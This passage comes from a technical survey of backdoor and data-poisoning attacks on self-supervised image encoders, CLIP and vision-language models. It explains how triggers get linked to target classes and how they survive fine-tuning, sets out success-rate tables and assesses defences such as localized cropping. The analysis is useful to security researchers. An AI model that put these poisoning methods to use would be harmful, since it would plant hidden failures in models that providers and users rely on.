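Vision-language models describe pictures or answer questions about them. They have no list of classes, so BadVision, by Liu and Zhang, uses a target image instead of a target class. The trigger is a faint pattern that covers the whole picture and is the same for every input. Liu and Zhang report success rates of nearly 100%, and a "relative error" in visual understanding of 77.6% across eight benchmarks.

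It is harder to make a triggered picture match a target image than to have it assigned to a target class. Liu and Zhang show this with two earlier attacks that poison the training data, one of them by Carlini and Terzis. They applied both to two versions of CLIP and measured how similar the embeddings of triggered pictures were to that of the target image. On pictures from COCO, the attack by Carlini and Terzis raised the average similarity from 0.120 to 0.126 on one version and from 0.232 to 0.265 on the other. The other attack did no better. Such attacks can change a picture's predicted class without bringing its embedding close to that of a particular image.

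The attack requires greater precision, but one trigger can serve many uses. Whether a user asks for a caption or asks about the weather, the model will tend to describe the target image. Products built on the same altered encoder could inherit the backdoor, but a model built on a different encoder would be unaffected.

Each trigger still leads to a single target image, so the model's answers have to fit that one scene. If the target image shows a dog on a beach, the attacker can't use the same trigger to make the model report a green traffic light, and some true answers will survive because they happen to fit both pictures. But an image can contain more than a class name does, so an attacker who wanted the model to report both a truck and a priority sign could choose a target image that shows both. The reported success rates do not measure how well the model would reproduce each detail, so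 they don't show whether this would work.

### When any wrong answer will do

An attacker who only wants the system to fail does not have to locate a class, because moving an image's embedding almost anywhere will cause errors. The attacker can therefore use the same trigger for every task.

AdvEncoder, an attack from 2023, is of this type. The attacker searches for one pattern that disturbs the encoder's embeddings whatever picture it is added to, and does not change the encoder, so there is no backdoor. Liu and Zhang also describe a version of BadVision without a target image, which they say is more efficient than the targeted one.

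An attacker who only wants wrong answers does better when the task has more classes. Suppose a trigger sends every picture to one point, and the classifier gives that point some arbitrary label. The answer is then wrong for every picture outside that class. If the K classes are equally common, the error rate is (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and almost 98% for 43. An attacker who wants one chosen label does worse with more classes, since an arbitrary point has about one chance in K of getting that label.

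In a task with two classes, even an attacker who will accept any error needs some control over which label a trigger produces. A trigger that makes a filter label messages as spam causes no error on a message that really is spam. Shen and colleagues' attacker therefore has several triggers and uses one whose label differs from the true one. Two triggers are enough if they produce different labels.

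The table compares the approaches.

| Approach | What the attacker must know beforehand | Triggers needed | Can the attacker choose the wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference images (Jia and colleagues; Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | The target class, and pictures of it that the classifier will recognise | One per class, shared by tasks that contain the class | Yes, in advance |
| Fixed vectors (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues; Shen and colleagues) | Nothing about the task | At least one per label, and usually more | Only among the labels that the triggers turn out to produce |
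| False objects in detection and segmentation (Liu and colleagues) | The target class and its typical texture | One per class | Yes, if the system has a category for the class |
| Target image for vision-language models (Liu and Zhang) | The image that the model should describe | One per target image | Yes, as long as the answers fit the target image |
| Untargeted disruption (AdvEncoder) | Nothing about the task | One | No |

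## Experiments that poison the training images

An attacker who only plants pictures on the web does not control the training, so they cannot add a loss term that moves triggered images (L0) or one that holds clean images in place (L2). The provider's own contrastive loss has to link the trigger to the target class, and the attacker can influence it only through the content of the planted pictures. The encoder usually still behaves normally on clean images because the attacker poisons so few pictures, 1% or less of the training data in most of these experiments.

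### How ordinary training can create the link

Contrastive training makes two random crops of each picture and pulls their embeddings together. Suppose a planted picture has a priority sign on one side and a white square on the other. Sometimes one crop will show only the sign and the other only the square. The loss then falls if the encoder gives the two crops similar embeddings, just as it would for two crops of one truck. If this happens often enough, the square alone gets an embedding like that of a priority sign. The provider has in effect trained on a version of L0 with randomly formed pairs.

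The earliest attack on images alone, SSL-Backdoor by Saha and colleagues, pastes a small coloured patch onto ordinary photographs of the target class, without trying to separate the trigger from the object. The main experiment used a 100-class subset of ImageNet as training data and put the patch on half the pictures of one class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the data.

Saha and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the patch's rigid appearance. Dogs vary from picture to picture, but the patch hardly changes between two views, so the encoder can easily match the views by detecting the patch. Because the patch appears only on pictures of the target class, the encoder learns it as part of that class's usual context. At test time, the patch outweighs the rest of the picture.

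Another experiment tested whether the attack works because the patch sometimes falls in only one of the two views. It changed the training of MoCo v2, a contrastive method related to SimCLR, so that one view came from the picture with the patch and the other from the same picture without it. False positives for the target class fell from an average of 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean encoder.

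The crops in the priority-sign example have less in common, which may explain why this result seems to contradict it. In the one-view test, both views showed the same dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog. Ignoring the patch also made the two views easier to match, since only one of them had it. When the crop with the trigger contains no part of the object, the encoder has little except the trigger to use for matching. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

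There is better evidence that the trigger has to appear on images from a single class. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who has the training images but no labels. When the attacker added the trigger to random images from the 100-class ImageNet subset, the attack succeeded 0.9% to 6.5% of the time across four training methods. When the attacker added it to a group of similar-looking images, 99.7% of which belonged to one class, the success rate was 50% to 74%. Accuracy on images without the trigger differed by at most 0.7 percentage points between the two cases. However, this attacker cannot choose the target class, which is whichever class the group comes from.

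The link is also less precise than the one L0 creates. Saha and colleagues aimed a trigger at Rottweilers in an encoder trained on all thousand ImageNet classes. The five most common wrong answers were all dog breeds, including Rottweiler, so the trigger often moved pictures close to the target class but not into it.

### Entangled features

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) give a mathematical account of the link between the trigger and the target class. In their attack, CTRL, the attacker adds a faint pattern to pictures of the target class. The pattern repeats across the whole picture, so nearly every crop contains it.

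Let x be such a picture and e the trigger. The paper assumes that the embedding of the triggered picture is a mixture of two parts:

$$f(x \oplus e) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(e)$$

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. If a plus sign marks the second view, the similarity that training tries to raise is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) \;+\; \alpha^2 f(e)\cdot f(e^+) \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(e^+) + f(e)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

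The first product compares the picture with itself, and the second compares the trigger with itself. The products in brackets compare the picture with the trigger. Training can also raise the total by raising the products in brackets. This makes the trigger's embedding resemble that of the target class, an effect Li and colleagues call entanglement.

The factor α(1 − α) is 0.25 when α is 0.5 but only 0.09 when α is 0.1 or 0.9, so a trigger that is very faint or very strong should create a weaker link. Under idealised assumptions about the encoder, the paper proves a related bound. The average similarity between a triggered picture from another class and a clean picture of the target class is at least

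$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.04 at α = 0.1, rises to 0.55 at α = 0.78 and falls to −0.05 at α = 0.95.

The paper's measurements matter more than the falling lower bound, which does not prove that the similarity itself falls. Li and colleagues looked at the 100 nearest neighbours of each triggered image in embedding space. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of neighbours from the target class rose from zero to 100% and then fell back to zero. The attack success rate also rose and fell, with a slight delay. In a classifier trained with labels, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

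Li, Pang and colleagues examined this difference in a follow-up study, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023). A network trained with labels can learn to give triggered images the target label while their embeddings form a separate cluster from those of clean target-class images. With contrastive training, the two clusters overlapped. In one test, triggered images made up about 31% of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images, roughly the same share as other clean images of that class.

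Their explanation is that a planted picture must be connected to the target class by its ordinary content and to the other planted pictures by the trigger. If the trigger overwhelms the content, the planted pictures still resemble one another but no longer resemble the class. Content and trigger features also develop together through the network's layers. A classifier using an early layer had 64.5% accuracy and a 15.2% attack success rate, while one using the last layer had 83.1% accuracy and an 86.4% attack success rate.

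With 1% of the data poisoned, CTRL succeeded 62% to 85% of the time on CIFAR10 but only 20% to 39% on the ImageNet subset. The paper's headline figure of 99% comes from CIFAR10, with a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned training images.

### The chance that two crops separate object and trigger

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that SSL-Backdoor links the trigger to the target class only weakly because both views come from a picture of that class. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, cuts an object out of a reference image and places it with the trigger in an unrelated scene. A pair of random crops helps the attack when one contains the object and the other contains the trigger. Zhang and colleagues calculate how often this happens.

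For crops of size s, let p₁(s) be the probability that the first crop falls entirely within the object and misses the trigger. Let p₂(s) be the probability that the second contains the whole trigger and no part of the object. Averaging over crop sizes gives

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where S, the largest possible crop size, is the picture's shorter side. A large crop cannot fit inside the object, and a very small one cannot hold the trigger, so only sizes in between contribute.

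The layout matters because enlarging the object raises one probability and lowers the other. If the object fills nearly the whole picture, hardly any crop can show the trigger without it, and if the object is tiny, few crops land inside it. The calculation simplifies real training by assuming square crops with evenly distributed sizes, but in the experiments the attack worked best at the proportions where the formula gives the highest probability.

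Even a low probability can be enough, because training draws new crops on every pass through the data. If p were 2%, 650 planted pictures would yield about 2,600 useful pairs in 200 passes.

To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues trained encoders with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet100-A), with 0.5% of the images poisoned. They then built classifiers for the same classes, another 100 classes (ImageNet100-B), pet breeds and flowers. PoisonedEncoder, an earlier attack, combines two pictures into one.

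| Attack | ImageNet100-B | ImageNet100-A | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline success rate) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| SSL-Backdoor | 14.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 1% |
| CTRL | 20.5% | 28.8% | 35.4% | 18% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 53.2% | 76.7% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| CorruptEncoder | 89.9% | 96.2% | 72.1% | 89% |

CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder used only three reference images each, while SSL-Backdoor and CTRL used 650, so having more examples of the target class does not explain CorruptEncoder's lead over those two. CorruptEncoder's success rate also varied less than PoisonedEncoder's across four target classes in ImageNet100-B, ranging from 84.3% to 99.4%, compared with 7.3% to 61%. CorruptEncoder barely changed accuracy on ordinary pictures, which went from 60.8% to 61.2% on ImageNet100-B. The largest drop was on flowers, from 70.8% to 69.7%.

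This attack has no equivalent of L1, which keeps the reference image in place when the attacker edits weights. Training can pull the reference object and the trigger towards each other, and the user's classifier may then misclassify the object. An extended version, CorruptEncoder+, uses some of the poisoned images to pull the reference object towards other examples of its class. With five additional example images, the attack's success rate on ImageNet100-B rose from 89.9% to 97.8%.

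### Making the encoder ignore the rest of the picture

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, use BadEncoder to explain why editing an encoder's weights works better than poisoning its training images. They attribute the advantage to L0, which increases the part of a triggered image's embedding that points towards the reference image and shrinks the rest, such as the features of a panda in the picture.

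If the part towards the reference image has length a and the remainder has length b, the cosine similarity is a/√(a² + b²). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving b alone raises it to 0.83.

The images planted by SSL-Backdoor and CorruptEncoder do not train the encoder to disregard other objects when the trigger is present. Noisy Alignment therefore combines a reference image of the target class with an unrelated picture, such as a panda, that carries the trigger. When random cropping takes one crop from each, training pulls the representation of the panda with the trigger towards the target class, and the encoder learns to disregard the panda when the trigger is present.

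Chen, Gui and colleagues tested the attacks under four training methods. The success rates below are for the 100-class ImageNet subset and include BadEncoder, which attacks the weights.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
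| BadEncoder (edited weights) | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Noisy Alignment ranks first among the data-poisoning attacks in every column, but it used about 650 reference images, as many as there were planted pictures, while CorruptEncoder+ used only its original small set. An attacker who can find only a few pictures of the target class cannot count on the higher figures.

The older attacks' results also differ greatly from those of Zhang, Liu and colleagues. With MoCo v2, SSL-Backdoor succeeds 50.9% of the time here but 5.5% in their closest test, and CTRL succeeds 28.8% of the time here but 1.1% in theirs. The two groups used different target classes and training settings, and each found its own attack the most successful. The ranking of the attacks is therefore less certain than it appears from either table.

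Random blurring is the likely cause of one disagreement. With SimCLR on CIFAR10, CTRL reached 85.3% in its original paper and 22.0% in the retest, but the rate rose to 81.1% when Chen, Gui and colleagues removed random blurring from the training procedure. Blurring evidently wipes out much of CTRL's faint pattern, and Li and colleagues do not include it in their list of image distortions.

The retest also shows why an attack's success rate should be compared with its rate on clean encoders. BLTO, an attack that generates a different trigger for each picture, succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR10. But its triggers look so much like the target class that they fooled clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time, so the backdoor added only 9 to 18 percentage points.

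### Captions as a shortcut

When training images have captions, the attacker does not have to rely on getting the right crops. Carlini and Terzis added a small patch to various images and gave them captions that mention the target class. Training then moves the embedding of each patched image towards that of its caption.

Training could reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the picture's and leaving the image encoder unaffected, which the attacker does not want. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions. They reasoned that the model could more easily change how it embeds the patch than how it embeds all those captions.

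In the resulting models, the embeddings of two pictures with the patch had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. This clustering is what lets a trigger produce one label. But the attack succeeded against zero-shot classifiers only about 50% of the time, so clustering does not guarantee that the pictures end up where the classifier assigns the target label.

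The backdoor sometimes fooled the zero-shot classifier but not classifiers trained on the embeddings. Carlini and Terzis do not explain why. One possible reason is that the planted captions pull images with the trigger towards the class's text embedding, which the zero-shot classifier compares images with. A trained classifier learns its boundaries from photographs of the class, whose embeddings may lie some distance from the text embedding.

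Larger models were also more likely to acquire the backdoor. Models with one million parameters never acquired it, those with five million did in some runs, and those with 30 million did in every run. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on clean images.

Chen, Gui and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate for Noisy Alignment on a CLIP model they trained from scratch on 50,000 image-text pairs. They say they poisoned 250 pairs, or 0.05% of the data, but 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5%. Another model trained from scratch in the paper had a 93.1% attack success rate and only 16.2% accuracy, so these small models are poor substitutes for a released CLIP.

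### Does the attack depend on the training method?

If the link between trigger and target class comes from matching two views of a picture, an encoder trained in another way should resist the backdoor. Saha and colleagues expected this of two older methods, Jigsaw and RotNet. Jigsaw trains a network to work out the arrangement of shuffled picture pieces, and RotNet trains it to tell how far a picture has been rotated. They also tested a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The table gives averages over ten pairs of trigger and target class. False positives are counted among about 4,950 triggered test images from outside the target class.

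| Training method | Matches two views? | Backdoored accuracy | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Yes | 50.1% | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Yes | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Yes | 60.1% | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | No | 20.2% | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | No | 20.3% | 49 | 63 |
| MAE | No | 64.6% | 13 | 82 |

As predicted, the attack had little effect on Jigsaw and RotNet. But their encoders are too poor for this to be a clean test. An encoder that barely represents the class "Rottweiler" may be unable to link the trigger to it, whatever its training method. The masked autoencoder is accurate, but Saha and colleagues retrained the whole model on labelled pictures, which could itself have weakened the backdoor. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the original training method or the retraining explains the result.

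When Saha and colleagues gave the classifiers ten times as many labelled pictures, poisoning the encoder lowered RotNet's accuracy on triggered images from 34.6% to 26.6%. MoCo v2's accuracy fell slightly less, from 57.5% to 51.0%. The trigger still caused errors in RotNet but no longer steered them towards the target class.

Results also vary among the view-matching methods. BYOL had three times as many false positives as MoCo v2, and BYOL's count ranged from 289 for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 for "gas mask". An attacker who does not know how the provider will train the encoder cannot predict the success rate with any confidence.

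A provider can keep view matching and change only the cropping. Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose localized cropping, which takes the second crop from a slightly enlarged region around the first. Two neighbouring crops usually both show the object, both show the trigger, or both show neither, so training rarely pairs the object with the trigger. The table shows how localized cropping affects CorruptEncoder when the task is ImageNet100-B.

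| Training procedure | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Usual random cropping | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Localized cropping | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| No random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Random cropping, but no other distortions | 44.7% | 69.3% |

Changing only how the crops relate to each other removed nearly all of the backdoor, which strongly supports the crop mechanism. The change also lowers accuracy by about five points, and a provider would see that loss on every task, whether or not anyone had planted pictures. The loss is hard to avoid because the encoder also learns from distant crops that a dog's head and tail belong together.

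Chen, Gui and colleagues tested a cruder defence against Noisy Alignment, forcing every crop to cover at least 80% of the picture. The attack's success rate dropped from 82.3% to 0.5%, but accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%. Neither result is much evidence about SSL-Backdoor, which Saha and colleagues say benefits when both views contain the patch. Neighbouring crops could make that more common.

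### Compared with editing the weights

| | Edited weights | Planted training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A copy of the encoder that people will download from them | Pictures that an honest provider will collect |
| Control over training | Complete | None |
| Typical success rate | Above 95% in the original BadEncoder tests | From about 1% to above 95%, depending on the attack and the training method |
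| How clean behaviour survives | A loss term preserves it | The planted pictures are few |
| Cost of another target | Another trigger in the loss | Another set of planted pictures |

An attacker can plant pictures even if the encoder's provider is honest, but may not be able to plant enough of them. At 0.5%, the rate in most of the image-only experiments, an attacker would need to plant two million pictures in a collection as large as CLIP's 400 million pairs. But the absolute number may matter more than the share. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in collections of 50,000 and three million, though 75 pairs lost some of their effect once the collection passed a million. They did not test collections near the size of CLIP's, and their result applies to pictures with captions.

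The fairest comparison of success rates is the retest by Chen, Gui and colleagues, which used the same training methods for both kinds of attack. On the ImageNet subset, BadEncoder's success rate was 12 to 30 points higher under three of the four methods. On CIFAR10, Noisy Alignment had the higher rate under three of the four, but it used 2,500 planted images there, which is 5% of the dataset, not the 0.5% the paper states.

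Editing an encoder's weights and poisoning its training images both usually leave accuracy on ordinary pictures within a point or two of the clean encoder's. An attacker who edits weights can measure the damage before release and adjust λ2. Someone who plants pictures can't measure it until the provider publishes the encoder, when it is too late to replace a badly chosen reference image.

Several triggers can share an encoder in either case. CorruptEncoder attacked three tasks at once. Noisy Alignment reached 97.4% and 98.3% in two tests with two target classes each, and 94.3% and 92.7% in two tests with four. In those tests, Chen, Gui and colleagues kept the number of planted pictures per class fixed, so four targets needed about four times as many as one. Each additional target therefore adds planted pictures that the provider could notice.

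## Experiments in which the user retrains the whole encoder

Most of the success rates so far come from classifiers built on a frozen encoder. Many users instead continue training the whole encoder on their own labelled pictures. This full fine-tuning takes more computing, but in one test by Wang, Liu and colleagues it raised the accuracy of a clean CLIP classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, from 78.5% to 83.9%. Fine-tuning also changes the weights that hold the backdoor.

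### What clean training does to a backdoor

Let f′ be the altered encoder and c the user's classifier. If the user freezes the encoder, a picture x with the trigger e gets the label c(f′(x ⊕ e)). Full fine-tuning replaces f′ with a new encoder f″, whose weights reduce the classification error on the user's own pictures. None of those pictures has the trigger, so the user's loss depends on the features f″ computes for priority signs, but not on those it computes for a horse with a white square.

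In the two-dimensional example, suppose adding the square to any picture moves it to 0 degrees, where the priority signs are. The user's training might move the priority signs to 40 degrees because that separates them better from a similar sign, and the classifier learns their new position from the labels. Pictures with the square may move too, but no term in the loss function makes them. If they stay at 0 degrees, the classifier may give them another label. Researchers call losing a learned behavior in this way catastrophic forgetting.

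Training on clean pictures neither rewards nor penalises the link between trigger and class. If a unit responds to the white square but outputs zero for every clean picture, this training barely changes the weights into and out of that unit. Training weakens the backdoor by changing weights that clean and triggered pictures share, so how much of the backdoor survives has to be measured. NeuBA's fixed vectors, for example, still controlled two-class image tasks after full fine-tuning, but much less reliably in networks with batch normalisation.

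### A backdoor that depends on frozen layers

Yao and colleagues' 2019 Latent Backdoor Attack avoids the problem by placing the backdoor in layers the user is unlikely to retrain. Someone who adapts a "teacher" network often freezes its first K layers and trains only the rest. The attack alters the early layers so that, at or before layer K, a triggered picture produces nearly the same internal values as a picture of the target class. The later layers receive only those values, so they treat the two pictures alike however the user retrains them. The attacker does not choose K, but can recommend a value in the model's instructions, as honest providers do.

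Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, first with three to 50 pictures of the target class and then with only one.

| Task | Layers in the network | Layers the user retrained | Success rate, several target pictures | Success rate, one target picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 1 | 96.6% | 46.6% |
| US traffic signs | 8 | 2 | 100% | 70.1% |
| Faces | 16 | 2 | 100% | 92.4% |
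| Irises | 16 | 1 | 100% | 78.6% |

In each of these tests, the user retrained at most two layers. For faces and irises, Yao and colleagues also varied the layer the attack targeted and the number of frozen layers. The success rate stayed at 100%, but the user never retrained a layer that the attack relied on.

Yao, Li and colleagues tried four defences, and only retraining more layers disrupted the attack. They warn that this may lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Poison-then-Hide* cites the conference version of their paper, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and reports that the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer. In *Poison-then-Hide*'s own tests with full fine-tuning, the attack also mostly failed, changing fewer than 3% of labels to the target. Those tests included no run with frozen layers, so they cannot show whether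 retraining erased the backdoor or the attack had failed from the start.

In the earlier comparison by Jia and colleagues, the Latent Backdoor Attack did far worse than BadEncoder, but this doesn't show which of the two better survives retraining. They gave the older attack the same single target picture as BadEncoder, along with either 10% or 50% of the test pictures from the other classes. With the larger share, its success rate on traffic signs rose from 7.14% to 12.63%, still far below the 70.1% that Yao and colleagues had reached with one picture in their own traffic-sign test. The explanation Jia and colleagues give for BadEncoder's lead concerns only how well each attack plants a backdoor. They attribute the lead to BadEncoder altering the encoder directly, while the older attack works through a classifier built on top.

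### Triggers that resemble the target class

Wang, Liu and colleagues designed TransTroj for users who retrain everything. They separate two kinds of similarity between a triggered picture x ⊕ e and a clean picture v of the target class. If f is the clean encoder, f′ the altered one and s cosine similarity, the attack should achieve both

$$s\big(f(x \oplus e),\, f(v)\big) > \varepsilon_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(v)\big) > \varepsilon_2$$

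where ε₁ and ε₂ are thresholds. Wang and colleagues call these pre-indistinguishability and post-indistinguishability. BadEncoder aims only for similarity after the attack. A white square does not resemble a truck to the clean encoder, and only the altered weights make the connection. TransTroj starts by fitting a faint pattern, spread over the whole picture, so that even the clean encoder finds triggered pictures similar to the target class. It then alters the weights to strengthen the similarity.

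A trigger made for sunflowers should be more likely to survive retraining because it activates some of the features that real sunflowers activate. The encoder uses those features to recognise sunflowers, so retraining should preserve them and the trigger's effect. Nothing in the user's data resembles a white square, so retraining would not preserve the square's effect in the same way.

Wang and colleagues go further and claim that fine-tuning does not change the similarity that existed before the attack, because that similarity does not depend on the backdoor. This is true of the clean encoder, but the user's pictures pass through a retrained encoder. Retraining could strengthen the sunflower features that only real photographs have and weaken those that the trigger imitates.

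The experiments covered three networks, each fine-tuned on six tasks. The table gives the success rates of BadEncoder and TransTroj in per cent, and the approximate number of images the user trained on.

| Task | Training pictures | BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | BadEncoder, VGG-11 | BadEncoder, ViT | TransTroj, ResNet-18 | TransTroj, VGG-11 | TransTroj, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
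| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 39,200 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 100 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Caltech 256 | 23,800 | 26.9 | 33.6 | 0.1 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 99.8 |
| Caltech 101 | 6,900 | 1.0 | 59.0 | 0.1 | 98.7 | 94.0 | 99.4 |
| Pet breeds | 3,680 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100 |

On CIFAR10, BadEncoder's rates for ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are close to the 10% expected if the trigger did nothing, but its rate for ViT is only 0.1%. The trigger was evidently still sending pictures to the wrong class, as with the truck photograph that gave a rate of 0.23%, so the ViT column is poor evidence of forgetting.

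BadEncoder did survive on pet breeds, the task with the fewest training images. Training made 20 passes through the data on every task, so the pet classifier received far fewer updates than the CIFAR ones, which may have left more of the backdoor intact. But ResNet-18 on Caltech 101 does not fit this pattern, and the target classes also differed between tasks.

The NeuBA baseline's success rate averaged 7% on ResNet-18, 55% on VGG-11 and 69% on ViT. NeuBA evidently started from worse encoders, because the clean ResNet-18 classifier for pet breeds was 60% accurate in its tests and 88% accurate in the others. Wang and colleagues also tracked success rates during retraining, which shows more directly whether the encoder forgets the backdoor. NeuBA's rate on Caltech 256 fell from 97.33% after the second pass to 46.32% after the twelfth. TransTroj's largest decline was on Caltech 101, from 99.71%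 after the first pass to 98.68% after the last. TransTroj usually changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than a percentage point, though pet-breed accuracy fell by about 3.5 points on VGG-11 and ViT.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the resemblance matters by replacing the fitted trigger with other patterns and keeping everything else the same. The network was ResNet-18 and the target class was "sunflower".

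| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.84% | 10.94% | 6.29% |
| Faint stripes | 1.43% | 90.61% | 74.69% |
| Random noise | 1.54% | 19.64% | 0.84% |
| Fitted to the target class | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% |

Only the fitted trigger worked in all three tasks, which supports the argument. But stripes reached 90.61% in one task without any fitting, so resemblance is not strictly necessary. The test also lacks frozen-encoder results for the other patterns, and some of them may never have produced a working backdoor.

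A more serious gap is that Wang and colleagues do not list a baseline success rate for their triggers on a clean encoder. If the clean encoder already represents a trigger much as it represents sunflowers, the trigger might fool a classifier built on that encoder without any backdoor, as BLTO's triggers often did. It is therefore unclear how much of the near-perfect success comes from the altered weights.

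The three networks in the large table also learned from labelled ImageNet pictures. The only self-supervised encoder in the study is CLIP, which Wang and colleagues tested on three of the six tasks. TransTroj succeeded 100% of the time on all three when CLIP was frozen, and 98.85% to 100% of the time after full fine-tuning. This drop of at most 1.15 percentage points is the clearest measurement of how much retraining weakens the attack. There are no BadEncoder or NeuBA results on CLIP for comparison.

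### Two ways to count success

*Poison-then-Hide* examines a harder case, in which the attacker's pictures and the user's pictures come from different collections. It reports two success rates. The looser one is the usual attack success rate. With y\* as the target label, the stricter one, the flip rate, is

$$\frac{\#\{\text{true class} \neq y^*,\ \text{label without trigger} \neq y^*,\ \text{label with trigger} = y^*\}}{\#\{\text{true class} \neq y^*\}}$$

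The flip rate counts only pictures that the trigger moves into the target class, while the looser measure also counts pictures that the classifier already put there. The difference is large when a task has few classes. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the classifier decides whether a sample contains a tumour, and the attacker's target is "no tumour". If half the samples are free of tumours, a trigger that does nothing scores about 50% on the looser measure. With ResNet-50, the Latent Backdoor Attack scored 57.02% on the looser measure but had a flip rate of only 1.89%.

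The flip rate can slightly understate an attack, because its denominator includes tumours that the classifier would have missed anyway. The attack in *Poison-then-Hide* scored 91.94% on the same test, with a flip rate of 71.81%. If half the samples were tumour-free and kept that label, about 84% of the triggered tumour samples were also labelled tumour-free. That 84% consists of the 72% of tumour samples whose label the trigger changed and another 12% that the classifier would have missed even without the trigger.

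### When the user's pictures differ from the attacker's

In the Camelyon17 test, users retrained the encoder on tissue from three hospitals and tested it on tissue from a fourth. On DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, the attack's success rate was 71.54% and its flip rate was 40.47%. On CLIP, the success rate was 73.32%, and the flip rate was 17 points higher than the next-best targeted attack's.

In a test with aerial photographs, the attacker used the RESISC dataset and the user UC Merced. Both contain the target class, "parking lot". The table gives averages over five runs.

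| Encoder | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Success rate | Flip rate | Flip rate of the next-best targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.00% | 94.11% | 87.46% | 17.93% |
| CLIP | 92.27% | 61.04% | 48.91% | 0.62% |
| DINOv2 | 91.34% | 55.78% | 39.74% | 5.29% |

The attack was weaker on CLIP and DINOv2 than on ResNet-50, though the flip rate for CLIP has a margin of error of 17 points. DINOv2 is the only purely self-supervised encoder of the three, because ResNet-50 was trained on labelled images and this version of CLIP was trained further with labels.

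The two rates are slightly inconsistent. If about one test picture in 20 shows a parking lot, then with a flip rate of 39.74% and an accuracy of 91.34%, the looser rate could be at most 51%, but it is reported as 55.78%. The figures may come from different sets of runs. Either way, the trigger controlled a large minority of pictures.

The attack's lead over older attacks also shrinks when the attacker and user take their images from the same collection. With ResNet-50 on Camelyon17, its success rate was 97.78%. Two earlier attacks that also rely on the user's fine-tuning, FAB and Hibernated Backdoor, reached 97.42% and 97.33%. On images of house numbers, all three attacks had success rates between 52% and 54%.

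An experiment with digits showed a limit of the attack. The attacker backdoored a ResNet-18 encoder using SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with the digit two as the target class. Users then retrained the encoder on either SVHN or MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| User retrained on | Test pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Success rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.37% | 54.10% | 45.22% |
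| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.18% | 11.55% | 1.07% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.39% | 10.37% | 0.04% |

The flip rate fell from 45.22% to 0.04% when the user retrained on handwritten digits, although the ten classes were the same. The looser rate was still 10.37%, but almost none of that was due to the trigger, since the classifier labelled 10.32% of the pictures "two" even without it.

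The flip rate probably fell mainly because the test pictures were handwritten, not because the user retrained on MNIST. In the middle row, the user retrained on house numbers, as in the top row, and the rate still fell to 1.07% on handwritten test pictures. The trigger apparently works on house numbers but not on plain strokes against an empty background. Testing the MNIST-trained classifier on house numbers would show whether retraining on MNIST also erased the backdoor, but *Poison-then-Hide* does not report such a test.

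Smaller differences also weakened the attack. When the researchers added noise to the UC Merced pictures, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 74.1% and the attack's success rate fell from 93.9% to 36.3%. Giving the user more training data had less effect. On house numbers, the success rate was still 55.29% when the user had about 200 times as many pictures as the attacker.

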